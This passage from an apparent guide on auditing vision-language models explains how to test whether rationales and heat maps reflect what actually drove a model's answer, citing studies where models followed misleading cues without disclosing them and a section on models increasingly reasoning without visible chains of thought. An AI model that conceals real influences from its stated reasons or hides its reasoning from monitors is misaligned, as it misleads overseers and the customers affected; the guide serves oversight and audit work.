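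The researchers could disable a facial movement by setting its value to 0. When they simply trained the language model to name the active movements, it dropped a disabled movement from its rationale only 6 percent of the time. It was relying on which movements and emotions usually go together, so it kept naming raised cheeks in a happy face even after the researchers had disabled that movement.

Their repair was to make each movement's value control how easily the language model could name it. Before the model chooses a word, the system adds this amount to the score of the word for movement $k$:

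$$\beta\,\min\left(z_k-\tfrac{1}{2},\,0\right)$$

Here $z_k$ is the movement's value and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. A value above one half adds nothing, while a value of 0 subtracts $\beta/2$, which makes the word very unlikely. With this change, disabling a relevant movement removed it from the rationale 62 percent of the time. As a control, disabling an irrelevant movement left the relevant ones in the rationale 64 percent of the time.

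These scores are far above 6 percent but well short of perfect, partly because a movement can't drop out of a rationale that never named it. An ordinary language model that received the movements as a written list scored 57 and 72 percent on a similar test, so the scores alone are no reason to prefer the repair. Its advantage is that the developers know why a movement appears in the text. The repair only links the words to the values, so Huynh and colleagues needed separate training to make the prediction depend on the right movements. When they scrambled the list of which movements belong to which emotion, the system learned to follow the scrambled list.

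An auditor can't add this repair to a model she can only query, but an insurer could ask its vendor for a roof system with a similar design. One part would rate the shingles, moss and gutters, and a second part would make the recommendation from those ratings alone. The insurer could then work out the reasons for a non-renewal by arithmetic, much as a lender does with a scorecard. But a date stamp could still affect the rating for missing shingles, so the auditor would need to test the first part by editing photographs.

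## Testing for influences the rationale leaves out

Suppose the roof model recommends non-renewal only when a photograph shows both missing shingles and a date stamp. When the auditor edits the photograph to restore the shingles, the recommendation changes to renewal, and her control edits have no effect, so "missing shingles" passes the test. Erasing the stamp would also have changed the recommendation, but the rationale didn't mention the stamp, so she had no reason to erase it.

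Editing the features a rationale cites sometimes shows that something else influenced the answer, but it can't show what. For example, the model may still recommend non-renewal after the auditor has edited out every defect it named. To identify the other influence, she has to start with a feature she suspects, test whether it changes the model's answers, and then read the rationales for the answers that changed.

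### Paired inputs

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) used this method on VLMs in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They asked a model each question twice, with a cue, such as a hint, that pointed to the right answer one time and the wrong answer the other. They call the difference in accuracy the accuracy gap, and it measures how strongly the cue affects the model.

The auditor of the roof model doesn't need to know the right answers, because she can count recommendations instead. In this invented example, she runs 200 photographs with and without a date stamp:

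| | Non-renewal without the stamp | Renewal without the stamp |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-renewal with the stamp** | 40 | 30 |
| **Renewal with the stamp** | 6 | 124 |

The stamp raises the share of non-renewals from 23 to 35 percent. To check that this isn't chance, she can use McNemar's test, as Balasubramanian and colleagues did. It looks only at the pairs in which the answer changed. If the stamp had no effect, the changes should go in each direction about equally often. With $a$ changes in one direction and $b$ in the other,

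$$\chi^2=\frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}=\frac{(30-6)^2}{30+6}=16$$

A result this large would occur by chance about six times in 100,000.

She then reads the rationales for the 30 stamped photographs that the model rejected only when they had the stamp. If three of the rationales give the stamp as a reason, the disclosure rate is 10 percent. She shouldn't expect 100 percent even from a perfectly faithful model, because the six changes in the opposite direction suggest that about six of these 30 changes were also due to chance, and in those cases the stamp had no influence to disclose.

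Researchers disagree about what counts as disclosure. Balasubramanian and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort each chain of thought by whether the model relied on the cue, mentioned it but discarded it, or didn't mention it, and they count only the first as faithful. Rahimiakbar and colleagues count any explicit reference to the cue as disclosure, even one that rejects it. The stricter definition is better for an audit because, if the stamp changed the recommendation, a rationale that dismisses it as irrelevant leaves the customer worse off than one that doesn't mention it.

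The order of work also matters, because an influence is much easier to spot in a rationale when the reader knows what to look for. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, added misleading text hints to maths problems presented entirely as images. A second model then read the chains of thought. When told that there might be a hint, it could often detect the hint's influence on models trained to reason at length. When asked only whether a model had relied on text or on the image, it often misclassified that influence as genuine visual reasoning. An auditor who reads rationales without a specific influence in mind faces much the same difficulty.

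### Hints, asterisks and thicker boxes

Balasubramanian and colleagues used 100 questions about depth from a collection called CV-Bench. Each asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, and coloured boxes mark the objects in the photograph. Models find these questions fairly hard, which makes shortcuts more tempting. The researchers tried three cues in the text and three rough equivalents in the image:

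| Cue in the text | Cue in the image |
|---|---|
| A hint that names an answer | A hint written on the photograph |
| Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| The two options in a different order | The two objects in swapped positions, left and right |

They tested 12 models and examined the reasoning only where a cue had a statistically significant effect. Four models (QVQ, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) had learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for reaching answers a program can verify. These four disclosed the cues much more often than the others and had smaller accuracy gaps. The other eight were ordinary models or had learned from examples of written reasoning, and their disclosure rates were effectively zero, however strongly the cue affected them.

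Even the four reasoning models disclosed visual cues less often than textual ones. They sometimes reported following a hint, but hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the positions of the objects. A cue's subtlety may matter more than whether it appears in the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues found that moving a written hint from the prompt into the image usually made little difference to how easily a reader could detect its influence. The two teams used different models and measures, so the question isn't settled. A date stamp is probably more like the thicker box than the hint, because it doesn't name an answer.

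The reasoning models were also more likely to disclose a cue when it pointed to the wrong answer. An auditor who reads only the files of customers whose complaints succeeded could therefore overestimate how often the model discloses the stamp, so she should also include decisions that look correct.

In some tests, the prompt also contained 25 worked examples in which the cue always pointed to the right answer. These examples made the reasoning models depend more on the cue but didn't make them disclose it more often. Many cues had a significant effect without any examples.

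### Influences that would sound unreasonable

Balasubramanian and colleagues also looked at two influences they hadn't planted. In the Waterbirds dataset, models classify birds as water birds or land birds, and the background can mislead them. In CelebA, models classify celebrities as blond or not blond, and the person's gender can mislead them because most of the blond celebrities in the dataset are women.

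Qwen2.5-VL-72B classified 98 percent of the birds correctly when the background matched the bird and 75 percent when it didn't. On hair colour, its accuracy was 92 percent when gender pointed to the right answer and 82 percent when it pointed to the wrong one. Its chains of thought identified the background as an influence 88 percent of the time but never identified gender as one. The other models showed a similar contrast, with disclosure rates of 41 to 94 percent for the background and no more than 1 percent for gender, although many chains of thought mentioned gender in passing.

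The researchers suspect that models disclose an influence when relying on it would sound reasonable. They have no theory to explain this, but it also fits their results on the depth questions. If they are right, rationales are least informative about the influences an examiner most needs to know about. A model might cite rust on a van but not the boarded-up shop behind it, even if both influenced its answer.

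These results also limit what an auditor can conclude from comparing types of training. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is one of the models that disclosed almost nothing on the depth questions. A vendor that advertises a high disclosure rate should have to specify which influence it tested.

These two datasets provide weaker evidence than paired questions do, because the researchers compared different photographs, which may have differed in other ways. An auditor who works only from past cases has the same problem.

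### When the reasoning supports the other answer

In some chains of thought, the model reasoned toward one answer and then gave the other, which Balasubramanian and colleagues call inconsistent reasoning. In one example, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that "the refrigerator is indeed closer to the camera than the door". Inconsistent reasoning was more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, which suggests that the model had worked out the right answer before the cue led it to switch.

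An auditor can screen for this in a file of past cases, without running the model or guessing what the influence might be:

1. She deletes the recommendation from each chain of thought, along with any sentence that states it.
2. A person or a second model reads what remains and decides which recommendation it supports.
3. She compares that with the recommendation the model gave, and looks at the mismatched cases for features they share.

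If the explanation describes a sound roof but the recommendation is non-renewal, something may have overridden the description. The mismatch could also be an ordinary mistake, since some reasoning chains were inconsistent even when the cue pointed to the right answer. A mismatch is a reason to run a paired test. Balasubramanian and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for screening and told it not to count cases where a model had only double-checked its answer.

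This screen will miss many unstated influences. Inconsistent reasoning was less common with visual cues, and a long, fluent chain of thought can work a misleading cue into a coherent argument. The screen also works only on reasoning written before the answer. The roof insurer's software prompts the model for a reason after it has recommended non-renewal, so the reason will nearly always support that recommendation.

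### Chest X-rays

Moll and colleagues applied a similar method to medicine. They asked six VLMs questions about chest X-rays and altered the text or the image to see how this affected the explanations. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) report in *Position, Not Provenance* that the cues included a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a box drawn on the X-ray.

An automatic evaluator scored the explanations on clinical fidelity (whether the reasoning is medically sound), causal attribution (whether the explanation attributes the answer to what influenced it) and confidence calibration (how sure the explanation sounds). To check the evaluator, the researchers had four board-certified radiologists score explanations as well. They measured agreement between the evaluator and the radiologists with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when two raters rank everything in the same order and 0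 when their rankings are unrelated. It was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and only 0.091 for confidence. All three figures were within the range of agreement among the radiologists, so at least some of the radiologists must have barely agreed with one another about confidence. Moll and colleagues advise caution about the confidence scores, and an auditor would do better to leave them out.

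Proprietary models scored 25.0 percent on attribution, and open-source models scored 1.4 percent. The gap on fidelity was much smaller, at 36.1 against 31.7 percent, so the open-source models' explanations were nearly as sound medically but almost never acknowledged the cue's influence. The contrast is fairly convincing because the evaluator's scores agreed best with the radiologists' on attribution. Still, 25 percent is a poor score, and a hospital that paid for a proprietary model would be wrong to assume that its explanations were complete. Some open-source models matched the proprietary ones on accuracy, which is what device regulators mostly look at.

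Moll and colleagues also found that a model can acknowledge a cue without basing its explanation on the image. Suppose a model writes, "The radiologist's note suggests fluid around the left lung, and the image supports this." The model has disclosed the note but may not have used the X-ray. The auditor can test this by keeping the note and replacing the X-ray with one of healthy lungs. If the model gives the same answer and explanation, its claim that the image supports the answer is false.

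### Newer models

In November 2026, Rahimiakbar and colleagues reported small tests of three more recent commercial models. Each scene had a misleading cue in the image and another in the text, both pointing to the same wrong answer. The table includes only scenes that a model had answered correctly without the cues.

| Model | Task | Followed the cues | Of those, mentioned a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
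| GPT-6 Luna | Comparing pictures | 19 of 22 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Colours of polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Recoloured photographs | 0 of 48 | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Comparing pictures | 19 of 21 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Colours of polygons | 15 of 36 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Recoloured photographs | 2 of 49 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Colours of polygons | 20 of 42 | 20 |

The set-ups differed, so these numbers can't be used to rank the models. But GPT-6 Luna ignored the cues completely on one task and followed them without mentioning them on another, which is a good reason to test a model on the insurer's own photographs. A language model judged whether each explanation mentioned a cue. In a sample that people checked, the language model's judgement matched their final verdict in 112 of 113 cases.

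If an insurer tells its model to disclose everything that influenced an answer, those influences may still affect the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked models to give their visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, the number of wrong answers that mentioned no cue fell from six to zero, but the model still followed the cues in 39. On 65 recoloured photographs, the same request raised the share of answers that followed the cues from 83 to 95 percent. Across 12 combinations of model and task, such errors became more common in seven and less common in three. Better disclosure would help the customer contest her non-renewal, but the insurer would still have to stop the date stamp from affecting its decisions.

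### Reasoning that is not written down

All these tests of disclosure depend on what the model writes, and it may write less in future. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents evidence that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says GPT-6 Astra can do this with problems that would take a strong maths student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to some changes in architecture and to better pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It also finds that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling the content of their reasoning. The high disclosure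 rates of the 2025 reasoning models may therefore not carry over to their successors.

The first half of a paired test would still work, because it compares only the answers. If the stamp changes the recommendation, the auditor will see the change even when the model outputs only "non-renewal".

When the model does write a chain of thought, the auditor can edit it and see whether the answer changes. Bhowal and colleagues changed one clinical detail in the reasoning of two medical VLMs, such as the side of the body or the severity of a finding, and checked whether the answer changed to match. When they inserted the edited text as the model's own reasoning, the answer followed it in 73.5 percent of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6 percent for MedGemma. When they presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures fell to 33.3 and 55.9 percent. An auditor who can only send the model messages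 can use only the second method, so she may underestimate how much the model's reasoning affects its answers.

She should also remove any statement of the answer from the text she inserts. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested a model on 50 scenes with misleading cues, giving it the reasoning it had written for the same scenes without the cues. It got 30 right. It got 38 right when they gave it only its earlier answer, and one right when they gave it the reasoning with the answer removed. The model seems to have been copying the answer more than following the reasoning.

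A chain of thought can affect the answer and still leave out an influence. The date stamp might lead the roof model to describe sound shingles as "worn", and that description might then lead it to recommend non-renewal. Editing "worn" to "sound" would change the recommendation, but only removing the stamp would show that the stamp had caused the description.

### Choosing which influences to test

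An auditor can't test everything in a photograph, so she needs a list of likely influences, and she can start with those the insurer's own process introduces. The process may add date stamps, contractors' logos, file names or inspectors' notes, and its prompt may always offer "renew" before "do not renew". The inspectors' notes deserve particular attention because Moll and colleagues found that text cues changed explanations more than visual ones did. She should also list anything more common among rejected roofs in the file, and anything that could stand in for a characteristic the law protects, such as the look of the neighbouring houses.

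Another model can suggest influences she wouldn't think of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the whole search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They tested text-only models that decide on loans, job applications and university admissions. A language model reads about 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes features that might affect them. It then writes versions of each application with and without each feature, and another model rejects edits that change anything else. The system reports a feature if it changes decisions significantly and the tested model cites it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

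On 2,500 invented loan applications, the search found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The model's explanations cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. For two applications with identical finances, the model treated the debt as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Each explanation would look fine in a refusal or approval letter, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared.

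An auditor could adapt this search to photographs by having a VLM propose the features and an image editor add or remove them. She shouldn't adopt the 30 percent threshold, though. It is useful for finding influences that a model's explanations usually omit, but a lender whose model mentioned a decisive influence 40 percent of the time would still send inaccurate letters to most of the affected applicants.

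Testing many features also produces false alarms. If 40 features have no effect, about two will still appear significant at the usual 5 percent level. Arcuschin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the level by the number of features, which for 40 gives 0.125 percent. The date stamp in the invented example would easily pass this stricter test, but a small effect might not. With 200 photographs, a shift of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about seven more changes in one direction than the other, which the test would probably miss.

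The auditor should also include plenty of photographs of borderline roofs, because a stamp can't reverse the recommendation for a roof that the model would reject anyway.

If none of the features has a significant effect, she can report that she found no unstated influence among the features she tested. She should list those features, along with the number of photographs, the smallest effect she could reliably have detected, and the version of the model and prompt. Finding no effect from a white date stamp in the bottom corner doesn't rule out an effect from a contractor's logo in the top corner, so it wouldn't support an insurer's claim that "nothing else affects the recommendation."

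## Testing heat maps and highlighted regions

An attribution map covers the whole photograph, so it could reveal an influence that isn't on the auditor's list. If a heat map is brightest over the date stamp, for example, she knows to try editing the stamp next. The insurer may also offer a map that is bright over the missing shingles as support for its explanation. Both uses require the map to mark the area that affected the recommendation, but in recent tests on VLMs, maps often marked the wrong area.

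### Four ways to make a map

| Method | How it works | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Shows how much weight the model gave each patch of the image as it wrote the answer | The model's internals |
| Gradients | Calculates how much the answer's probability would shift if values inside the model, or in the image, changed slightly | The model's internals |
| Masking | Covers parts of the image and records how far the answer's probability falls | Queries and output probabilities |
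| Pointing | Asks the model for the coordinates of a box around its evidence | Queries |

Each method has several versions. A VLM has many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, so whoever makes the heat map has to pick one set or combine them. Attention rollout combines them by multiplying the weights through the layers. Among the masking methods, occlusion slides a small patch across the image, while RISE covers random combinations of patches and is used to estimate which ones affected the answer.

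Masking is the closest of the four to editing the photograph, and it has some of the same problems, since a black square on a roof may look like damage. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that masking works on any black-box model but rates existing versions as only moderately faithful. It describes gradients through the visual encoder as an unreliable guide to what causes a VLM's answer, because the answer also depends on the text.

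Doubts about heat maps are older than VLMs. A well-known check from 2018 scrambles a model's learned weights and regenerates the map. If the map looks the same, it doesn't reflect anything the model learned. Researchers still use the check. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), scrambling the later layers of a sign-language recogniser made its maps almost uniform. Passing the check shows that the map depends on the model, but not that it marks the right area.

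### The overlap score

Researchers usually judge a map by comparing it with a box that a person has drawn around the evidence. The standard score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both cover divided by the area that either covers:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

Suppose a roof inspector's box around the missing shingles covers 400 small squares of the photograph. The map marks 600 squares, and 200 of them are inside the box. Together, the
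 box and the marked area cover 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 squares, so the IoU is 200/800, or 0.25. Precision and recall help to interpret this score. Precision is the share of the marked area inside the box (200/600, or 0.33), and recall is the share of the box that the map marked (200/400, or 0.50).

Many tests count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. This is fairly strict, because a box of the right size scores only 0.5 if it is shifted sideways by a third of its width. But a high score is easier to get when the target is large. If the missing shingles filled 40 percent of the photograph, a map that marked every square would score 0.40 with perfect recall.

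A more basic problem is that the score measures agreement with the inspector. If the roof model relied only on the date stamp, a faithful map would mark the stamp and score 0, while a misleading map of the shingles would score well. Developers can also train a model to agree with people's markings. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) reward a VLM during training when its heat maps overlap with boxes people have drawn. They report that this makes the model's reasoning more faithful, but a vendor that trained its model this way couldn't cite a high overlap score as independent evidence.

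### An X-ray benchmark with a causal check

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by testing maps only where they had evidence that the expert's box contained something the model needed. They took three public collections of chest X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around abnormalities, and asked six open models whether each image showed the abnormality. They kept a case only if it passed three checks:

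1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer changed when an image editor removed the abnormality from the box.
3. Its answer stayed the same when the editor altered the area outside the box.

Of the 37,020 combinations of the six models and 6,170 questions, 1,880 (about 5 percent) passed. Xiong and colleagues used these cases to compare 11 existing methods with their own, MedFocus. They converted each heat map into boxes around its brightest areas before scoring it. The table gives the mean IoU as a percentage.

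| Method | Type | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attention head | Attention | 16 | 7 | 14 |
| Attention rollout | Attention | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Attention | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Gradients | 39 | 8 | 23 |
| GradCAM | Gradients | 34 | 9 | 20 |
| GradCAM++ | Gradients | 31 | 7 | 18 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 12 | 9 | 13 |
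| Occlusion | Masking | 22 | 14 | 21 |
| RISE | Masking | 19 | 10 | 17 |
| Asking for a box | Pointing | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Asking for a description, then outlining it with a separate tool | Pointing | 38 | 8 | 22 |
| MedFocus | Masking | 54 | 15 | 33 |

Gradient-weighted attention scored best among the existing methods on two of the three collections, apparently by marking nearly the whole image. Its recall was between 99.9 and 100 percent, and its precision was almost identical to its IoU, as expected from a method that does this. The score of such a method is just the share of the image that the expert's box fills, so an auditor could not use its map to locate the evidence.

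The models did badly when they had to point to the evidence for their answers. Their boxes overlapped with the verified evidence by 2 to 8 percent on average, even though all of these answers were correct and depended on that evidence.

The scores also depend on how bright an area must be to count as marked. When Xiong and colleagues tuned this threshold for each method and model, average IoU rose from 14 to 25 percent for a single attention head and from 13 to 26 percent for integrated gradients. Recall rose from about 22 percent to more than 70 percent for both, while precision fell slightly. An insurer could therefore make the same heat map look precise or vague by changing the colour scale, so an auditor should ask for the underlying numbers.

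### Masking named regions

MedFocus masks parts of the body instead of small squares. It locates 11 regions on the X-ray, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching the image to a normal X-ray on which the regions are already marked. It then blacks out a box around each region in turn and measures how much less likely the model's original output becomes. With $v$ for the original image, $v_c$ for the image with region $c$ blacked out, $q$ for the question and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ for the output, the drop is

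$$\Delta_c=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\;\log p(t_i\mid v,q,t_{<i})-\log p(t_i\mid v_c,q,t_{<i})\right)$$

Here $t_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. If the output is the single word "yes" and blacking out the heart lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.30, the drop is $\log(0.90/0.30)$, or about 1.10. MedFocus reports the region with the largest drop. Because it takes the maximum with zero, MedFocus ignores any token that becomes more likely without the region, and so doesn't count evidence against the answer.

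The method also blacks out four pairs of regions, such as both lungs, which helps when either region alone would be enough for the model to give the same answer. If no region or pair brings the output's probability below 75 percent of its original level, MedFocus marks the whole image. This is a sensible way to record that it found nothing, although marking the whole image still earns an overlap score above zero.

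MedFocus scored 54, 15 and 33 percent on the three collections. Xiong and colleagues ran a good control on a subset of the cases. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 when they blacked out the region MedFocus had chosen, and 0.57 when they blacked out an area of the same size elsewhere. The chosen regions clearly affected the model's answers, but a black box of that size had a large effect almost anywhere.

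### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark keeps only correct answers, so it leaves out the ones an auditor most wants explained. Xiong and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably define the right map for a wrong answer. Excluding wrong answers is reasonable for a benchmark based on experts' boxes, but a customer who loses her insurance because a model wrongly classified her roof as damaged needs an explanation more than one whose roof is damaged.

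The filter also removes right answers that the model reached for the wrong reason. Gemma3-4B answered 85 percent of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3 percent of the questions passed all three checks. Some of the other correct answers may have depended on a label or a piece of equipment outside the expert's box, much as the roof model might depend on the date stamp. The benchmark therefore can't show whether any method would find such an influence. MedFocus could not identify a label in the corner, because its list contains only parts of the body. A similar method for roofs would need "date stamp" on its list, so the auditor would again have to guess what to test.

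Xiong and colleagues asked only about abnormalities that the experts had marked, so the correct answer to every question was "yes". The results therefore don't cover cases where a model finds nothing wrong, and it isn't obvious which region a heat map should highlight as evidence that a lung is clear.

Xiong and colleagues evaluated their own method on their own benchmark, which is another reason for caution. They took the method's 11 regions from ImaGenome, the collection on which it scored highest. It beat the best existing method by 15 percentage points on ImaGenome, 10 on PadChest-GR and one on VinDr-CXR, where the abnormalities were smaller. They have released their data and code, so other researchers can repeat the comparison. The poor results for existing methods are easier to accept because a separate team found much the same.

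### Whether the model uses the image at all

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, found that attention maps did not show which patches of a chest X-ray mattered to a model's answer. They covered each small patch in turn, recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell, and compared the results with the model's attention map. On a scale where 1 means both rank the patches in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated, three versions of MedGemma and Qwen3-VL scored between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second collection, the MedGemma models scored about 0.06.

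They also measured how much of each map fell inside outlines drawn by radiologists, and for the VLMs it was never more than 22 percent. But older X-ray classifiers passed the same localization tests, even though one of them put only about 21 percent of its map inside the outlines. The low figure is therefore weaker evidence against the VLMs' maps than the comparison with patch masking.

A fifth model, LLaVA-RAD, seemed to do better, with a score of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1 percent of the time. Software can produce a heat map even for a model that ignores the image, and the map may not show this.

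Answering without relying on the image is common enough to check for first. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. On questions where the abnormality was always present, as in the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, a model that received only the text scored 91.8 percent. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) found that replacing the image with a similar one lowered four models' accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones.

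Lotfinia and colleagues tested for this by replacing each X-ray with one from a patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. Four systems that did use the image changed 48 to 60 percent of their correct answers. The auditor can run the same test by giving the roof model a photograph of a sound roof and leaving the customer's other details unchanged. If the model still recommends non-renewal, she should look for the cause in the text, or in something the two photographs share, before she turns to heat maps.

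Even in those four systems, covering the area a radiologist had marked with a box changed only 6 to 34 percent of correct answers. Two radiologists who read the covered images changed 38 and 13 percent of their own correct answers, so the rest of the image often contained enough evidence, and the models weren't necessarily at fault. Two radiologists also reviewed a sample of 120 boxes; one judged only 58 accurate and the other only 47. A map can therefore get a low overlap score because the expert's box is wrong, so an auditor who uses an inspector's boxes should have a second inspector check them.

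### Asking stronger models to point

The models in these tests were fairly small. Attention and gradient methods can't be used on a commercial model whose internals are secret, but the model can be asked to point to a region of the image. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave several frontier models 418 requests such as "Locate the liver", which is easier than finding the evidence for an answer. GPT-5.5 did best, with a mean IoU of 0.24. Putting the same box in the middle of every image scored 0.10, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

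Small targets were much harder. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.44 on the largest quarter of targets and 0.06 on the smallest quarter, so a model that can outline a roof may be unable to point to a missing shingle. Some models also confused left and right. When the request named a side, GPT-5.1 put its box on the wrong side of the image in 42 of 56 cases, while GPT-5.5 never did.

Training can remove a model's ability to point to regions of an image without making its answers worse. When Chen and colleagues trained a small model only on medical questions and answers, its answers on one benchmark improved greatly, but it didn't produce a usable box for any of the 418 requests. Adding examples with randomly shuffled boxes made it produce a box every time, with a mean IoU of 0.02. Adding correct boxes instead raised the mean IoU to 0.36 on images it hadn't seen in training, and its answers remained about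 as good. An insurer should therefore ask what its vendor trained the model on, and shouldn't assume that a model can locate anything just because it produces boxes.

Models can do just as badly when pointing to evidence in documents, which matter more to lenders. In *RAPTOR+*, Abioye, Khan and colleagues (2026) had models extract information from synthetic cancer referral forms and draw a box around the source of each item. Claude Opus 4.6 read 95.2 percent of the fields correctly, but only 0.2 percent had both the right value and a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. A small model the team trained for the task reached 60.6 percent. Boxes around single lines of text are thin, so a slight shift greatly lowers the IoU. When a box only had to be mostly inside the correct area, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 1.2 to 41.4 percent, but Claude reached only 1.0 percent.

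Newer models may point more accurately, and an auditor can check by asking the model to locate something she can already see, such as the date stamp. But an accurate box doesn't necessarily show what caused the answer. The model produces the box on request, just as it produces a written rationale, so the auditor has to test both in the same way.

She should do this by covering the box rather than cropping the photograph to it. When Chen and colleagues cropped images to the correct organ, accuracy on questions with short, fixed answers fell by 1 to 18 percentage points across all four models they tested. The models may have needed the surrounding anatomy, or the crops may have been unfamiliar to them, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

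### When the answer depends on the question

Another common test of a map, the deletion test, doesn't need an expert's box. Researchers remove the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and measure how quickly the model's confidence falls. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, point out that the test fails when the model can answer from the question alone. If the question is "Is there a tennis racket?", the model may guess "yes" without using the image, so its confidence stays high even after researchers use a perfect map to remove the racket.

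They propose removing the highest-ranked parts of the image and the highest-ranked words, separately and together. With $f$ for the model's confidence in its original answer, the interaction is

$$f_{\text{both removed}}-f_{\text{image parts removed}}-f_{\text{words removed}}+f_{\text{nothing removed}}$$

These invented figures show how it behaves:

| | Nothing removed | Image parts removed | Words removed | Both removed | Interaction |
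|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| The image makes no difference | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

The full score averages this over different amounts removed, together with a matching calculation that starts from nothing and adds the parts back. It is useful for checking whether a map finds the parts of the image and question that work together. It doesn't replace a general test of faithfulness, because a map that correctly finds both parts gets a negative score when either is enough on its own, as in the last row.

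Ky and colleagues compared eight methods on three small open models. Two methods designed specifically for VLMs averaged 0.081, barely above the 0.073 for random maps, while the best method, which adapts an older attention-based technique, averaged 0.102. They suggest that the two newer methods mark the objects a person would notice, whether or not those objects combined with the question to produce the answer. This is plausible, but the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between cases, which had standard deviations of 0.10 or more. An auditor can check by asking the roof model about the chimney instead. If the map still highlights the shingles, it probably marks whatever stands out.

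*Tracing the Evidence* also tests its maps both ways, removing image tokens alone and then image and text tokens together. The choice of test can greatly change how a method ranks. Attention rollout came last of the 12 methods that Xiong and colleagues compared, but second of the eight that Ky and colleagues compared. The two studies also used different models and images, but a vendor that calls its heat maps "validated" should still have to say which test they passed.

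The auditor can avoid much of this dispute by testing the map on the insurer's own photographs. If covering the marked area changes far more of the model's recommendations than covering an equal area elsewhere, she has evidence that the marked area matters, whichever method produced the map.

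## When an explanation counts as audit evidence

An auditor who has edited photographs, added date stamps and covered parts of heat maps still has to decide what her results entitle her to report. Financial auditors decide this for every set of accounts, and they have standards for it. *AS 1105* is the evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Many other countries use or adapt an international standard, ISA 500. The UK edition is *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator. Both standards concern financial statements, so neither binds someone auditing the roof model, but their criteria for judging an invoice also work well for a rationale.

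### Sufficient, relevant and reliable

Both standards require sufficient and appropriate evidence. Sufficiency is the amount of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Auditors need more evidence when the risk of error is higher and less when the evidence is better. But the PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type can't compensate for poor quality. For example, if an insurer gives an auditor 10,000 fluent rationales that are all consistent with the recommendations, the evidence is still weak.

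Relevance is the connection between the evidence and the claim, and it depends on where the auditor starts. In the FRC's example, an auditor who checks the debts in a company's books may find that some are overstated, but she won't find debts the company left out. To find those, she has to start with something else, such as unpaid invoices. In the same way, testing the features a rationale cites won't identify a date stamp that it omits.

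Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtained it directly, or if it is an original document. A rationale is weak on independence, because it comes from the system whose recommendation it is meant to justify. The nearest equivalent in accounting is an answer the auditor gets by questioning the company's own staff, a procedure called inquiry. The PCAOB doesn't accept inquiry alone as enough evidence to conclude that a company's controls work.

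However, the FRC notes that inquiry can produce evidence that something is wrong, and the same is true of rationales. If the roof model writes "the photograph is dark", the auditor has a good reason to test whether darkness affects its recommendations. A rationale of "missing shingles" would give her no reason to assume that darkness had no effect.

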